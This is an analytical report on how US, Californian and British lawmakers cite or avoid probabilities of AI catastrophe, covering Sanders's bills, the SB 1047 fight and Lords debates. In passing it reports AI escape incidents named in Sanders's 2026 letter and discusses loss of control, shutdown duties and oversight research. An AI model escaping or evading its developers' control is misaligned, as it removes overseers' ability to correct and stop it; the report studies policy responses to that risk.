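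The senators encouraged committees to consider rules based on what tests show AI systems can do, and to look for substitute measures where tests could not measure a capability directly. They also asked for a framework to determine when the government should require an evaluation before a model's release. Under this approach, a demonstrated capability would trigger regulation, not an expert's forecast. Young had asked for something similar in December.

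The roadmap does address probabilities in its pages on national security. The senators acknowledged "significant" uncertainty about AGI and a lack of agreement on its definition. They encouraged committees to define it, to estimate both "the likelihood of AGI development and the magnitude of the risks", and to base policy on the results. Separate estimates are more useful than a single p(doom), because someone who gives 5 percent may think AGI is unlikely but very dangerous, or almost certain but fairly safe, and these beliefs call for different policies. The senators gave no estimate themselves.

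The most prominent number in the roadmap is the $32 billion a year that the senators endorsed as a minimum for spending on AI innovation outside defense, a target they took from an earlier national commission. Their funding list includes safety-related items, such as the US AI Safety Institute and facilities for testing AI, along with chip research and election security.

### Officials' figures and questions in the House

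Lina Khan, then chair of the Federal Trade Commission, put her p(doom) at about 15 percent in a podcast interview in late 2023. She was unusual among serving officials in answering the question, which Schumer declined to answer. The commission works mainly on consumer protection and competition, and it does not use a 15 percent chance of catastrophe as a test in either field. Advocates can cite the figure as evidence that a senior regulator took the danger seriously, but it was her personal estimate, not an agency finding.

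House members have also asked about extinction without requesting a number. On 16 April 2026, a House Oversight subcommittee held a roundtable with company executives and academics. Rep. Eli Crane, an Arizona Republican, asked whether anyone on the panel believed "we might be simultaneously engineering our own destruction". Robert Atkinson, founder of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, replied, "I don't think it's going to kill us." *Lawmakers gathered quietly to talk about AI* (2026), an article posted by Rep. Dave Min's office, describes the exchange and includes no risk figure from anyone.

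Atkinson nonetheless wanted the federal government to "seriously fund AI safety research", because people need to know much more about how the models work. He opposed extinction warnings, so he disagreed with the witnesses who frightened Blumenthal, but he agreed with Schumer about research. Asking him for the percentage chance of a catastrophe would have emphasized the disagreement.

To illustrate the danger of AI, Rep. Raja Krishnamoorthi of Illinois told a House hearing in 2025 that OpenAI's chief scientist had wanted to build a bunker before the company released AGI, and he displayed the quotation. He said he was working on an AGI Safety Act, which would require AGI to be aligned with human values and to obey the laws that apply to people. Mowshowitz, who reproduces the remarks in *Congress Asks Better Questions*, mocks Krishnamoorthi's talk of "a rogue AI army" but believes this kind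 of thinking can still lead to important truths.

### Sanders in 2026

Sanders has used Hinton's figure more prominently than most lawmakers, but not consistently. The table shows how he described the gravest danger and what he asked for on five occasions up to August 2026.

| Date in 2026 | Occasion | How he described the danger | Main request |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 February | Senate speech | "A real chance" that people lose control to AI | Halt to new AI data centers |
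| 25 March | Data center bill | Hinton's "10 to 20 percent chance" | The same halt until safeguards become law |
| After 25 March | Wall Street Journal op-ed | "A real chance" that AI wipes out humanity | Passage of the moratorium |
| 29 April | Panel at the Capitol | Hinton's 10 to 20 percent | International cooperation |
| 10 August | Letter to three chief executives | Recent incidents and a "real risk" of losing control | Pause in AI development |

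In the February speech, which the Congressional Record printed as *Artificial Intelligence* (Sanders, 2026), Sanders said AI and robotics could replace 47 percent of truck drivers, 64 percent of accountants and 89 percent of fast food workers. He gave no percentage for the existential threat, saying only that Hinton and many other experts had told him of "a real chance" that humans could lose control. In the same speech he announced that he would soon introduce a bill against new data centers, so he had settled on the policy before he put Hinton's figure into the bill.

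His op-ed, *AI Is a Threat to Everything the American People Hold Dear* (Sanders), opened with five poll results, including one in which 74 percent of Americans thought the government was not doing enough to regulate AI. But when he cited Hinton, he again wrote "a real chance", although the bill he was promoting contains the numerical range. His earlier Guardian article, *AI poses unprecedented threats. Congress must act now* (Sanders), also gave no number and described "a very real fear" that AI could replace humans in controlling the planet.

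Accounts differ on the date of the April panel where Tegmark told Sanders that Hinton's range was too low. Pekingnology, which published the transcript, dates it to Friday, 30 April. Semafor's *Sanders convenes US, Chinese scientists on AI* (2026) and Broadband Breakfast both place it in Washington on the evening of Wednesday, 29 April. The two Chinese panelists joined by video at 7 a.m. on Thursday, Beijing time, which may explain the discrepancy.

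Sanders convened the panel himself and asked the questions. It was not a committee hearing, although a machine-written summary, Citizen Portal's *Experts tell Senate HELP committee unchecked AI development could threaten humanity* (2026), describes committee members questioning witnesses. Sanders was the ranking member (the leader of the minority side), not the chair, of the Senate's Committee on Health, Education, Labor, and Pensions (HELP). The transcript begins with his welcome and contains no swearing-in, whereas Blumenthal had put his witnesses under oath in 2023. Tegmark's answer is therefore a public statement to a senator, and citing it as sworn testimony would be inaccurate.

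The transcript supports the claim that three of the four panelists agreed that warnings like Hinton's were not overstated, though Broadband Breakfast reports that all four did. Tegmark and Krueger gave their own figures. Zeng said "I should agree" and spoke of catastrophic risk without giving a number. Sanders instead asked the fourth panelist, Xue Lan of Tsinghua University, whether countries had come together effectively to address the threat. Xue said their efforts were "not enough and not very effective", and listed uncertainty about AI risks as one reason.

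Tegmark said his answer rested on a paper his group had recently published at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. He did not name it, but he was probably referring to *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek and colleagues, 2025), which estimates how often weaker AI systems succeed in supervising stronger ones. To estimate the probability that civilization will end from those results, he would need further assumptions about whether companies rely on such supervision, what an unsupervised system would do, and whether anyone could stop it. He did not set these out for Sanders. He argued instead that companies openly intend to build superintelligence and that the smartest species at a zoo is not the one in the cages. Those points are a reason for concern, but they are not enough to derive a probability above 20 percent.

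Critics largely ignored the numbers and focused on who was invited. Before the event, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and the investor Marc Andreessen objected to the inclusion of Chinese scientists. Sanders replied that if Trump could meet President Xi, scientists could meet too. After the event, a Washington Post editorial called his idea of cooperation a dangerous "fantasy". On 11 May, ahead of talks between Trump and Xi, Sanders proposed in his office's *Sanders Statement on Upcoming U.S.-China AI Talks* that top scientists from both countries share technical information and agree on "AI redlines" for dangerous behavior.

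In his letter of 10 August to Altman, Amodei and Mark Zuckerberg, Sanders (2026) cited recent events rather than a risk figure. They included the Hugging Face break-in, similar escapes that Anthropic and Meta had reported, and the reported use of AI to create new viruses. He also quoted the companies' own promises, such as OpenAI's 2025 pledge to "halt further development" if capabilities reached a "critical" threshold before strong safeguards were in place.

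A company that has promised to stop in certain circumstances should stop when they arise, whatever anyone's p(doom), so this argument depends on whether they have arisen. Sanders asserted that AI capabilities "HAVE reached a critical threshold", but he did not compare the incidents with the companies' definitions of "critical", and the companies could dispute the point. He warned that he and his colleagues would act if the companies did not. In September he announced a bill to ban superintelligence permanently, as Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) reported, and arranged for Hinton to brief senators in private, according to The Next Web's *Bernie Sanders convenes a private Senate briefing on AI dangers*.

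### From warnings to bills

Sen. Bernie Sanders and Rep. Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez of New York announced the AI Data Center Moratorium Act on 25 March. *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*, from Sanders's office, described the bill as "a reasonable pause" to ensure "the safety of humanity". At the launch, Sanders called AI "literally an existential threat to the existence of the human race", according to NOTUS's *Bernie Sanders and Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez Want to Halt Data Center Production*.

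The U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* cites Hinton's figure in its findings, the opening part of a bill where the sponsors explain why Congress should act. The first group of findings has ten entries, each about a prominent person in technology or business. Six concern job losses, and only Hinton's gives a probability of catastrophe. The drafters quoted Amodei twice in the same group, once on jobs and once on humanity's readiness for "almost unimaginable power", but did not use his 25 percent estimate. The second group includes the pause letter and the 2025 call to prohibit superintelligence, but not the extinction statement.

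The binding sections would stop the construction and upgrading of AI data centers until Congress passes laws that meet a long list of conditions. Those laws would have to require government approval of AI products before release, partly to ensure that they do not threaten "the future of humanity". Other conditions cover sharing AI's economic gains with workers, electricity bills, the climate, local consent and union jobs. The bill would also ban exports of AI computing hardware to countries without comparable laws.

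Only the approval requirement has an obvious connection to Hinton's warning, and Congress could delete his sentence without changing anyone's legal duties. The figure may still help persuade members to support the bill, but there is little sign of that so far. The bill is unlikely to advance in either chamber, according to an Associated Press story carried by WRTV, *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez push bill to impose AI data center moratorium* (2026). Rep. Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez introduced the House version on 24 June. Her opening argument, quoted in her office's *Ocasio-Cortez Introduces House Version of the AI Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), is about surveillance and sexually explicit deepfakes.

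Lawmakers' warnings have more often come without numbers. Blumenthal mentioned possible extinction when he proposed an agency and licensing, Schumer's group referred to doomsday scenarios in its roadmap, and Krishnamoorthi told his story about the bunker when he announced the AGI Safety Act. The sponsors of the data center bill also invoked an extreme danger, but of these four proposals and reports, only that bill quotes a risk figure. Four cases are far from a complete count of AI legislation, and a warning that precedes a proposal did not necessarily cause it. Still, they suggest that lawmakers have seldom needed a probability to justify a proposal.

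Drafting may be part of the reason, because a bill has to state who must do what, and when the duty applies. Russell's ban on self-copying systems could be written that way, as could a requirement to test models for particular capabilities, but an estimate of the chance of extinction contains no such instruction. The numbers in the data center bill that would help determine whom it binds are measures of electricity. One part of its definition covers sites that draw more than 20 megawatts and can either deliver 20 kilowatts to a single rack of servers or cool the hardware with liquid.

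## The documents of California's SB 1047 fight

In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, a bill meant to prevent catastrophes from the most powerful AI models, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. The bill dealt with mass casualties and large-scale damage, and its findings, definitions and duties do not mention extinction. Supporters and opponents brought extinction into the debate, but neither the bill's author nor its leading critic in Congress estimated its probability.

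### What the bill would have required

State Senator Scott Wiener, a San Francisco Democrat, introduced SB 1047 in February 2024. The final text, the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), covered any AI model that took more than 10^26 arithmetic operations to train, at a cost of over $100 million. It also covered companies that trained such a model further, using at least 3 × 10^25 operations at a cost of over $10 million. In June 2024 the most advanced models had used roughly a tenth of the main limit, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2024), so the bill was written for models that did not yet exist.

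Before training a covered model, a developer would have had to protect it against theft and misuse, make sure it could be shut down promptly, and write a safety protocol describing how it would be tested. Before releasing the model, the developer would have had to assess whether it could cause or "materially enable" a *critical harm*, and take reasonable care to add safeguards. The bill would have banned the release of any model that posed an "unreasonable risk" of such a harm. Developers would also have needed a yearly independent audit from 2026, and would have had to report safety incidents to the state attorney general within 72 hours.

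The bill defined a critical harm as any of the following:

- mass casualties from the creation or use of a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure;
- mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage from a model that acts with limited human oversight and does something that would be a crime if a person did it;
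- other grave harms to public safety and security of comparable severity.

Human extinction would meet SB 1047's definition of "critical harm", but so would a cyberattack that killed nobody and did $500 million of damage. The attorney general could therefore have enforced the bill without taking a view on whether AI might cause human extinction.

The bill did not say how probable a critical harm had to be before the risk became unreasonable. To decide whether a developer had taken reasonable care, a court would have considered four factors, none of which required a p(doom): how good the developer's safety protocol was, how faithfully the developer followed it, how the developer compared with similar companies, and how rigorously it had investigated the risks.

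The attorney general could have sought a fine of up to 10 percent of the cost of the computing power used to train the model, and up to 30 percent for a repeat violation. A company that had spent $200 million on computing could have been fined up to $20 million for a first violation and $60 million for a later one. The fines would have applied only if the violation had caused death, injury, theft or harm to property, or posed an imminent threat to public safety.

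### How supporters described the risk

Legislative staff used stronger language about extinction than Wiener did. Their analysis for the Assembly privacy committee's hearing on 18 June opens by quoting three paragraphs from that month's right-to-warn letter, including its warning of a loss of control "potentially resulting in human extinction". The staff repeated those words in their own assessment, calling the bill "a strong framework for effective oversight" in the face of that danger.

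Further on, the committee papers reproduce a long passage from an earlier analysis by California's Senate Judiciary Committee (2024), which had considered the bill in April. The passage quotes two paragraphs of the 2023 pause letter and the whole extinction statement, and lists Hinton, Bengio, Altman and Amodei among the statement's signatories. Committee members who read the papers therefore saw warnings of extinction but no probabilities.

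In their commentary, Assembly staff asked whether the model then behind ChatGPT could cause a critical harm and answered, "Possible, but unlikely." That is the closest the commentary comes to giving a probability.

In making the case for acting early, they quoted the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, which argued that governments that wait for concrete harms before regulating frontier models will almost certainly be too late, because AI advances and spreads faster than legislatures act. Their case did not depend on the odds of extinction. An opponent can dispute the think tank's claim by pointing to how quickly earlier AI capabilities spread or how quickly lawmakers have responded to other dangers, both of which are much easier to check than a forecast of human extinction.

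In his own statement in the same document, Wiener wrote about advances in medicine, better wildfire forecasting, and the lessons of letting new technologies grow unchecked. He did not mention extinction or any specific catastrophe.

Three organizations sponsored the bill: Economic Security California Action, the youth group Encode Justice, and the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, the advocacy arm of the group that published the extinction statement. In the arguments the committee printed, the Action Fund warned that Californians' safety "could be imperiled" and that national security could suffer serious harm. Encode Justice stressed that the bill applied only to very large and expensive models. Neither gave a percentage for any risk. At the hearing, the chair allowed each side two witnesses with two minutes apiece, according to CalMatters' *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer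 Protection* (2024), so the written analysis could cover far more of the argument than the testimony could.

Senator Scott Wiener's office was just as sparing with risk figures in its press releases. Its releases on the Assembly vote, the final Senate vote and the veto describe the dangers as cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction and "automated crime". In *Senator Wiener's Landmark AI Bill Passes Assembly*, Hinton calls the risks "very real" but gives no number. Dan Hendrycks, who had organized the extinction statement a year earlier, used the bill's term and spoke of "the risk of critical harm".

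*Senator Wiener's Landmark AI Bill Heads to the Governor*, from Senator Scott Wiener's office, cited a survey in which 70 percent of AI researchers believed safety should have a higher priority in AI research. In the same survey, 73 percent expressed "substantial" or "extreme" concern about AI falling into the hands of dangerous groups. The release on the veto repeated both figures.

Neither release names the survey, but it was very probably the 2023 researcher survey. In it, Grace and colleagues asked which scenarios warranted "substantial" or "extreme" concern and found broad agreement that research on reducing AI risks deserved a higher priority. They also added questions about a range of risks that were not in their 2022 survey, so that survey is an unlikely source for the 73 percent.

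If so, Wiener's office could also have quoted the survey's median estimate of 5 percent for extinction or similar disempowerment, but didn't. Leaving it out made sense for this bill. A terrorist group with an AI-designed virus is an example of the first critical harm on the list, whereas citing extinction would have made people ask why a bill about $500 million in damage needed that estimate. The 73 percent figure is also easier to defend, because a researcher could find such an attack very concerning even while considering it improbable.

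Some supporters spoke more openly about extinction to an audience already worried about it. *Californians, tell your reps to vote yes on SB 1047*, an appeal on the Effective Altruism Forum, said the bill would help "decrease existential risk". People who wanted to argue that the bill was really about extinction could cite this appeal or the legislature's own analyses.

### Lofgren's objection and Wiener's reply

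Representative Zoe Lofgren, whose district includes San Jose, was the senior Democrat on the House Science Committee. In a letter to Wiener on 7 August, published by the House Science Committee Democrats (2024), she made the *speculative-harm objection*, the argument that law should address demonstrated harms rather than hypothetical ones. She wrote that the bill was "heavily skewed toward addressing hypothetical existential risks" and largely ignored misinformation, discrimination, nonconsensual deepfakes, environmental damage and job losses. She saw "little scientific evidence" of advanced models leading to mass casualties or dangerous weapons, and cited a paper on openly available models to support this.

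Wiener replied on 11 August. The table sets his answers against her objections.

| Subject | Lofgren, 7 August | Wiener, 11 August |
|---|---|---|
| Kind of risk | The bill is skewed toward hypothetical existential risks | It is about tangible dangers, such as new pathogens and attacks on the power grid or banks |
| Present harms | The bill largely ignores them | California deals with them in separate bills, nine of which he listed |
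| Federal role | Her committee has jurisdiction over AI | Congress has passed very little major technology law, so the state must act |
| Speed | The bill moved faster than she expected | An outline had been public since September 2023, and the bill had passed five committees and a floor vote |
| Standards | The federal guidance it relies on does not exist yet | A detailed federal draft exists, and waiting for complete clarity means never legislating |
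| Shutdown | "Kill switches" would destroy businesses built on AI models | The duty applies only to models in the developer's possession |
| Small companies | The bill would be bad for startups | It covers only models that cost over $100 million, or very expensive modifications of them |
| Economy | Companies may leave or withhold their models | The bill applies to anyone doing business in California, and similar predictions had proved false |

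He added that the bill would make companies carry out safety tests they had already promised to perform.

On existential risk, Wiener complained that some opponents regularly dismissed the bill's supporters as "doomers" worried about science fiction. He wrote that, whatever one thought of "Terminator"-style risks, "those risks are not the focus of this legislation". The bill's text is mostly consistent with this. Its findings mention weapons of mass destruction and cyberattacks, and its definition of critical harm does not require a threat to humanity as a whole.

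Lofgren had some basis for linking the bill to extinction. Its third critical harm involved an AI system acting with little human oversight, and the bill would have required developers to be able to shut a model down, a precaution against losing control of it. Seven weeks before her letter, the Assembly committee had presented the bill as a response to a loss of control that could end in extinction. Wiener could fairly say that extinction was not the bill's focus, though some of the bill's provisions would have been useful against a rogue AI.

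His evidence for the nearer dangers was expert opinion and early test results. Kevin Esvelt, a biologist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, expected that advanced models would soon be able to create new pathogens. An expert who had tested one model intensively said that such tools had become "quite good" within a year. OpenAI and Anthropic had both identified weapons of this kind as a potential threat from their models.

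This evidence did not fully answer Lofgren. Wiener emphasized harms he called "catastrophic (though not necessarily existential)", and dropping extinction from the argument made the danger more concrete. But nobody had caused mass casualties with an AI model, so these harms were still hypothetical in Lofgren's sense. The same objection can be raised against any law designed to prevent a first catastrophe.

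Lofgren's point about priorities was weaker. A legislature can pass one bill on deepfakes and another on weapons, and Wiener counted about 30 AI bills still pending in Sacramento. Her point would have been stronger if SB 1047 had displaced some of those bills, but she gave no example.

The bill's wording also supported Wiener's position better than Lofgren's. Lofgren wrote that companies would have to "adhere" to federal guidance, but both the text the Assembly committee proposed in June and the final version required them only to consider it. The committee had also limited the shutdown duty to models and copies under the developer's control, so a company that had downloaded an open model would not have had to fear suddenly losing it.

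Lofgren was right that methods for testing AI systems were immature. Dario Amodei had told the US Senate much the same a year earlier. A company required to judge whether its model posed an unreasonable risk of helping to make a biological weapon would have had no agreed test to use. Wiener thought companies could use best practices as they developed, while Lofgren wanted the tests to be developed first.

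Both sides also made economic forecasts. Lofgren warned that companies might incorporate elsewhere or keep their models out of California, and said this was "not entirely speculative" because Meta had recently withheld a model from Europe. Meta's decision is a real precedent, but a company's choice about one product in Europe is only weak evidence of what it would do in its home state. Lofgren's warning would also be open to the speculative-harm objection if she held it to the same standard.

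### The letters to Newsom

Lofgren soon had allies in her own party. On 15 August, eight House Democrats from California, including Anna Eshoo and Ro Khanna, wrote to Newsom asking him to veto the bill. According to Roll Call's *Members of Congress pushed back on California's AI bill* (2024), the letter said the bill had "very little public safety benefit".

Wiener amended the bill substantially at about the same time. He dropped the proposed regulatory division and the threat of perjury charges, and replaced a duty to give "reasonable assurance" of safety with a duty to take "reasonable care". The critics acknowledged these improvements in a letter to the Assembly speaker on 19 August, published by the House Science Committee Democrats (2024), but still saw "substantial problems" with the way the bill worked.

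Eight business and policy groups, including the trade association NetChoice, made a stronger version of the speculative-harm objection. In a letter published by NetChoice (2024), they called the harms "entirely theoretical" and said there were no real-world cases of people using such models to cause mass casualties. The R Street Institute's *Coalition Urges Governor Newsom To Consider Vetoing SB 1047* lists the other signatories, among them the Chamber of Progress and TechFreedom.

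The groups also quoted academic research which concluded that language models like ChatGPT "pose no existential threat to humanity" because they cannot learn independently or acquire new skills. They used this in a paragraph about weapons, but it does not support that paragraph well, because someone who wants help making a weapon needs a model that already has the relevant knowledge, whether or not it can teach itself more. The research also concerned existing models, while the bill covered much larger ones that companies had yet to build.

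Other business letters focused on liability and economic harm. The California Chamber of Commerce (2024) told Newsom on 6 September that promoting AI safety was critical, but that the bill demanded "unrealistic guarantees" and imposed liability "regardless of culpability". A week earlier, the Software and Information Industry Association and the Consumer Technology Association had written, in a letter published by SIIA (2024), that the bill would undermine innovation, hurt California's economy and weaken national security. Investors including Andreessen Horowitz and Y Combinator also opposed the bill.

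In June, the California Chamber of Commerce told the Assembly committee that the bill was vague, expensive to comply with and risky for developers. It adopted the objection that the bill addressed speculative harms after Lofgren made it. Two days after her letter, CalChamber Alert's *CalChamber, Tech Experts, Leading Calif. Democrat Oppose AI Bill* (2024) quoted her line about "hypothetical existential risks". For a business group, a prominent Democrat with authority over federal AI policy was a much better messenger than a company with money at stake. The chamber already opposed the bill, so her objection gave it an additional argument.

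Lofgren did not mention Hendrycks or quote anyone's risk estimate, and neither did the trade associations in the arguments that the Assembly committee printed. Hendrycks would have been an obvious target for opponents who wanted to use a supporter's p(doom) against the bill, because his center's advocacy arm sponsored it. Wiener's complaint about the word "doomers" suggests that opponents attacked supporters for their beliefs more generally, which didn't require quoting anything that a supporter could correct or put in context. Opponents may still have used Hendrycks's estimates on social media or in private meetings, which these letters would not show.

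### The votes and the polls

The state Senate first passed the bill in May by 32 votes to 1. The Assembly passed the amended version on 28 August, by 49 to 15 according to Wiener's office. Fortune (2024) reported 41 to 9 that day, probably from an incomplete count, and another published total is 48 to 16. The Senate approved the amendments the next day by 29 to 9, or 30 to 9 in a different count.

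When the Senate voted 32 to 1 for the bill, senators had the Judiciary Committee's analysis, which quoted the pause letter and the extinction statement. Those warnings did not make the bill unacceptable to the Senate. Opposition there grew from one vote to nine over the summer, after Wiener had softened the bill and while companies, trade associations and House Democrats were campaigning against it. The quoted warnings were the same, but opponents had begun to use existential risk as an argument against the bill. It is impossible to tell from the votes alone how much of the added opposition came from that argument and how much from the rest of the campaign.

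Pollsters reached very different results depending on who was paying and how they described the bill.

| Who commissioned the poll | Who answered | What the question described | Support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial Intelligence Policy Institute, a think tank that favors regulation | Californians | Safety tests, and liability for catastrophic harm if a company had not taken precautions | About 70% in late August |
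| Center for AI Safety | Californians | Tests and safeguards against financial disruption, power cuts and biological weapons | 77% |
| Economic Security Project, linked to one of the bill's sponsors | Registered voters across the US | Almost the same tests and safeguards | 78% |
| California Chamber of Commerce, an opponent | Not stated in published summaries | Possible fines of tens of millions of dollars for small startups, and companies leaving the state | 28% |

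The institute's two earlier polls found support of about 59 percent in July and 65 percent in early August. In the chamber's poll, 46 percent were opposed and 26 percent neutral. The 50-point gap between the highest and lowest results reflects the questions more than voters' views. The chamber's question was the most misleading, since the bill would have covered a small startup only if it spent more than $100 million training a model or more than $10 million modifying one. The other questions were closer to the bill's text, but they described dangers that almost everybody wants to prevent and left out the arguments against the bill.

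None of these wordings mentions extinction. The sponsors' own polls used examples like those in Wiener's press releases, such as biological weapons and attacks on the power grid. Their results suggest that a bill like this could attract wide support without mentioning extinction, but they cannot show whether mentioning it would have raised or lowered support.

### The veto

Newsom returned the bill unsigned on 29 September. In his veto message, Newsom (2024) does not mention extinction, existential risk or anyone's probability estimate. He gave these main reasons:

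- The bill singled out models by their cost and size, though smaller, specialized ones might prove just as dangerous, and so it could give the public "a false sense of security".
- It took no account of whether a system was used in a high-risk setting, made critical decisions or handled sensitive data, and it applied strict standards to "even the most basic functions" of a large system.
- It lacked a basis in what he called an "empirical trajectory analysis" of AI systems and their capabilities.
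- It might hold back innovation, in a state that he said was home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies.

Senator Scott Wiener thought Newsom's reasons for the veto contradicted one another. In *Senator Wiener Responds to Governor Newsom Vetoing Landmark AI Bill*, from his office, he summarized them as a complaint that the bill "doesn't go far enough, yet goes too far". The reasons can be reconciled, because a rule based on how dangerous a system is in use could cover a small model that designs toxins and exempt a large one that sorts photographs. But a rule based on the setting would miss the case that worried Wiener most, in which a person gets help with a pathogen from a general chatbot. That person is using one of the chatbot's basic functions, in a setting that no regulator would have marked as high-risk.

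Newsom's reasons match the business lobby's arguments more closely than any complaint about extinction. In June the California Chamber of Commerce had objected that the bill regulated AI technology "as opposed to its high-risk applications", which is essentially his second reason. His concern for innovation also appears throughout the trade associations' letters. His first reason does not match, because business groups were not asking for rules that also covered smaller models.

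Lofgren had written that she supported AI governance "to guard against demonstrable risks to public safety", and Newsom used those exact words to praise federal work on AI guidance. He also contrasted the bill with more than a dozen he had just signed that addressed "specific, known risks". The shared wording suggests that he or his staff knew her argument well. Lofgren welcomed the veto in *Ranking Member Lofgren Commends Governor Newsom for Veto* (2024), from the House Science Committee Democrats, and repeated that rules on AI risk should rest on "empirical data".

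However, Newsom rejected the strongest form of the speculative-harm objection. He agreed with Wiener that California "cannot afford to wait for a major catastrophe", disagreed with people who saw no problem to solve, and thought a California-only law might be justified. This suggests that he did not regard catastrophic risk as science fiction, though he may only have been trying to console the bill's supporters.

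A veto message gives a politician's public reasons, and pressure from donors or employers would not appear in one. Newsom faced considerable pressure from both sides. Google, Meta and OpenAI opposed the bill, while Anthropic and Elon Musk cautiously supported it, according to Axios' *Newsom vetoes controversial California AI bill* (2024). At least 113 current and former employees of leading AI companies had also urged him to sign. Newsom sought further advice from a group of experts that included Fei-Fei Li, a prominent AI researcher. Fortune (2024) noted that she had been a vocal opponent of the bill and that her own AI startup had raised $230 million. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025), the working group he convened after the veto helped shape a narrower law.

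The documents therefore offer little evidence that talk of extinction led to the veto of SB 1047. The bill's scope, its possible damage to innovation and the opposition of large companies explain the veto better, and Newsom cited the first two himself. He also demanded empirical evidence, so doubts about hypothetical harm probably contributed. But the same demand would have applied if the bill's supporters had never mentioned extinction, because the bill addressed models nobody had built and disasters that had not occurred.

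## Political debate in Britain, the European Union and the United Nations

Members of the British Parliament have quoted probabilities of AI catastrophe in debate, but British ministers, EU lawmakers and UN officials have usually warned of extinction or loss of control without giving a probability. The EU's AI Act imposes the firmest legal duties in any of these settings, and it does not mention extinction or give a probability of catastrophe.

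### Sunak's speech and the Bletchley summit

Prime Minister Rishi Sunak quoted the extinction statement in full on 26 October 2023, a week before he hosted the first global summit on AI safety. In *Prime Minister's speech on AI*, Sunak (2023) said there was a risk that humanity could lose control of AI completely "in the most unlikely but extreme cases". He told people not to lose sleep over it and added that some experts thought it would never happen. He said leaders should still act because the consequences would be so serious and many of AI's own developers were giving the warning.

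In the same speech, Sunak said Britain's answer was "not to rush to regulate", partly because nobody could write sensible laws for something they did not yet fully understand. He announced an AI Safety Institute, since renamed the AI Security Institute, to test new models for dangers ranging from bias to the most extreme risks. The extinction statement may have helped him justify the institute, but it cannot explain all of the spending, because the government had promised £100 million for an AI taskforce a month before the statement appeared.

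Sunak said he did not want to be alarmist, but Heale (2023), in *Sunak sounds the alarm on AI*, thought the nickname "Dr Doom" suited him at some points in his speech.

The government published its own papers on AI risk the same day. In one, the Government Office for Science concluded that there was too little evidence to rule out an existential threat from future AI, though many experts thought it very unlikely and saw few plausible ways it could happen. The office also explained that an AI system would need to be given, or to gain, some control over important systems such as weapons or finance before it could pose such a threat. That explanation is more useful to a minister than a percentage alone, because it identifies systems that need protecting.

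At the summit, 28 countries and the European Union signed the Bletchley Declaration, which warns of "serious, even catastrophic, harm" from the most capable models. It does not mention extinction or give a probability. China and the United States both signed, so the wording had to be acceptable to governments that disagreed on much else. A week earlier, Sunak had said that countries did not yet have "a shared understanding of the risks that we face". He wanted them to agree on a first statement about the nature of those risks and to have an expert panel, like the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, assess the evidence. His proposal led to the International AI Safety Report.

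### A forecast from the House of Lords

Three months later, the House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee's *Large language models and generative AI* (2024) went further than Sunak by giving a forecast with time frames, though in words rather than percentages. The committee thought existential risks were almost certain not to materialize within three years and highly likely not to within ten. It considered a catastrophe that killed thousands of people in Britain unlikely within three years, but could not rule one out.

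British intelligence analysts use a standard scale on which "highly likely" means roughly 80 to 90 percent. On that scale, the committee's forecast would leave a 10 to 20 percent chance of an existential disaster within a decade, the same range as Hinton's estimate. The committee probably did not mean this. It called apocalyptic fears exaggerated and said they must not distract policymakers from more immediate issues, according to Decision Marketing's *Govt's AI apocalypse fears 'put UK tech goldrush at risk'*. SCL's *House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee publishes report about LLMs* (2024) reported that the committee also thought the government had become too focused on a narrow view of AI safety.

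Although the committee played down the risk of extinction, it called for mandatory safety tests for high-risk models. Near-term dangers such as cyberattacks and terrorist content were enough to justify its recommendation. Sunak, by contrast, had put off legislation even though he had quoted the extinction statement.

The Lords debated the committee's findings in November 2024. Lord Strasburger, a Liberal Democrat, said the risks ran "from minor through to catastrophic", according to Hansard's *Large Language Models and Generative AI*. By January 2026 he was quoting percentages for the risks.

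### The Lords debates of January 2026

Peers held short debates on advanced AI on 8 January (Hansard, 2026) and 29 January 2026 (Hansard, 2026). The table shows how seven peers described the danger and what they wanted.

| Speaker | Description of the danger | Policy |
|---|---|---|
| Lord Fairfax, 8 January | The extinction statement, and a 10 to 25 percent chance of AI "destroying humanity" | Ban superintelligence in Britain and seek an international ban |
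| Lord Goldsmith, 8 January | The extinction statement | Prohibit superintelligence until people know how to control it |
| Lord Hunt, 29 January | "Catastrophic, irreversible loss of control" in the worst case | International moratorium |
| Lord Strasburger, 29 January | A survey result of at least 10 percent, and a range of 5 to 20 percent | Moratorium and binding international regulation |
| Baroness Foster, 29 January | "Extinction risk", with no number | International prohibition |
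| Lord Markham, 29 January | "Risks of 10% or so" | Research, monitoring and kill switches, but no one-sided moratorium |
| Lord Tarassenko, 29 January | "Real risks", with experts divided over timing | Consult on regulation and consider compulsory testing |

Fairfax attributed his figure to Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic. Amodei had given that range as the chance of a catastrophe on the scale of civilization, but Fairfax presented it as the chance of humanity's destruction. Fairfax also used the older of Amodei's two estimates, as the briefing sheet for Congress later did.

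Strasburger said a majority of AI researchers in a 2022 survey saw at least a 10 percent chance that superintelligence "could cause an outcome as bad as human extinction". This slightly overstated the result, since the share was 48 percent on the closest question. He took the 5 to 20 percent range from "reviews of expert reviews" but did not name any, so the range was hard for other peers to check.

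Strasburger added that even a 1 percent risk would be unthinkable in aviation or the nuclear industry. Regulators in those industries limit the chance of an accident per flight or per year of operation, and they can check those limits against long experience. AI researchers were estimating the chance of a single event that has never happened. His comparison shows that a 1 percent risk would be intolerable by ordinary standards, but it is not evidence that the risk is that high.

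Markham agreed that 10 percent was "pretty significant" but opposed a unilateral moratorium. He argued that a nuclear weapons program needs huge facilities that other countries can see, whereas a rogue state could develop superintelligence in secret. He worried more about North Korea or al-Qaeda developing it first than about the West's own projects. His position depends on who would control the technology, so persuading him that the risk was 20 percent might only make him keener for the West to develop it first.

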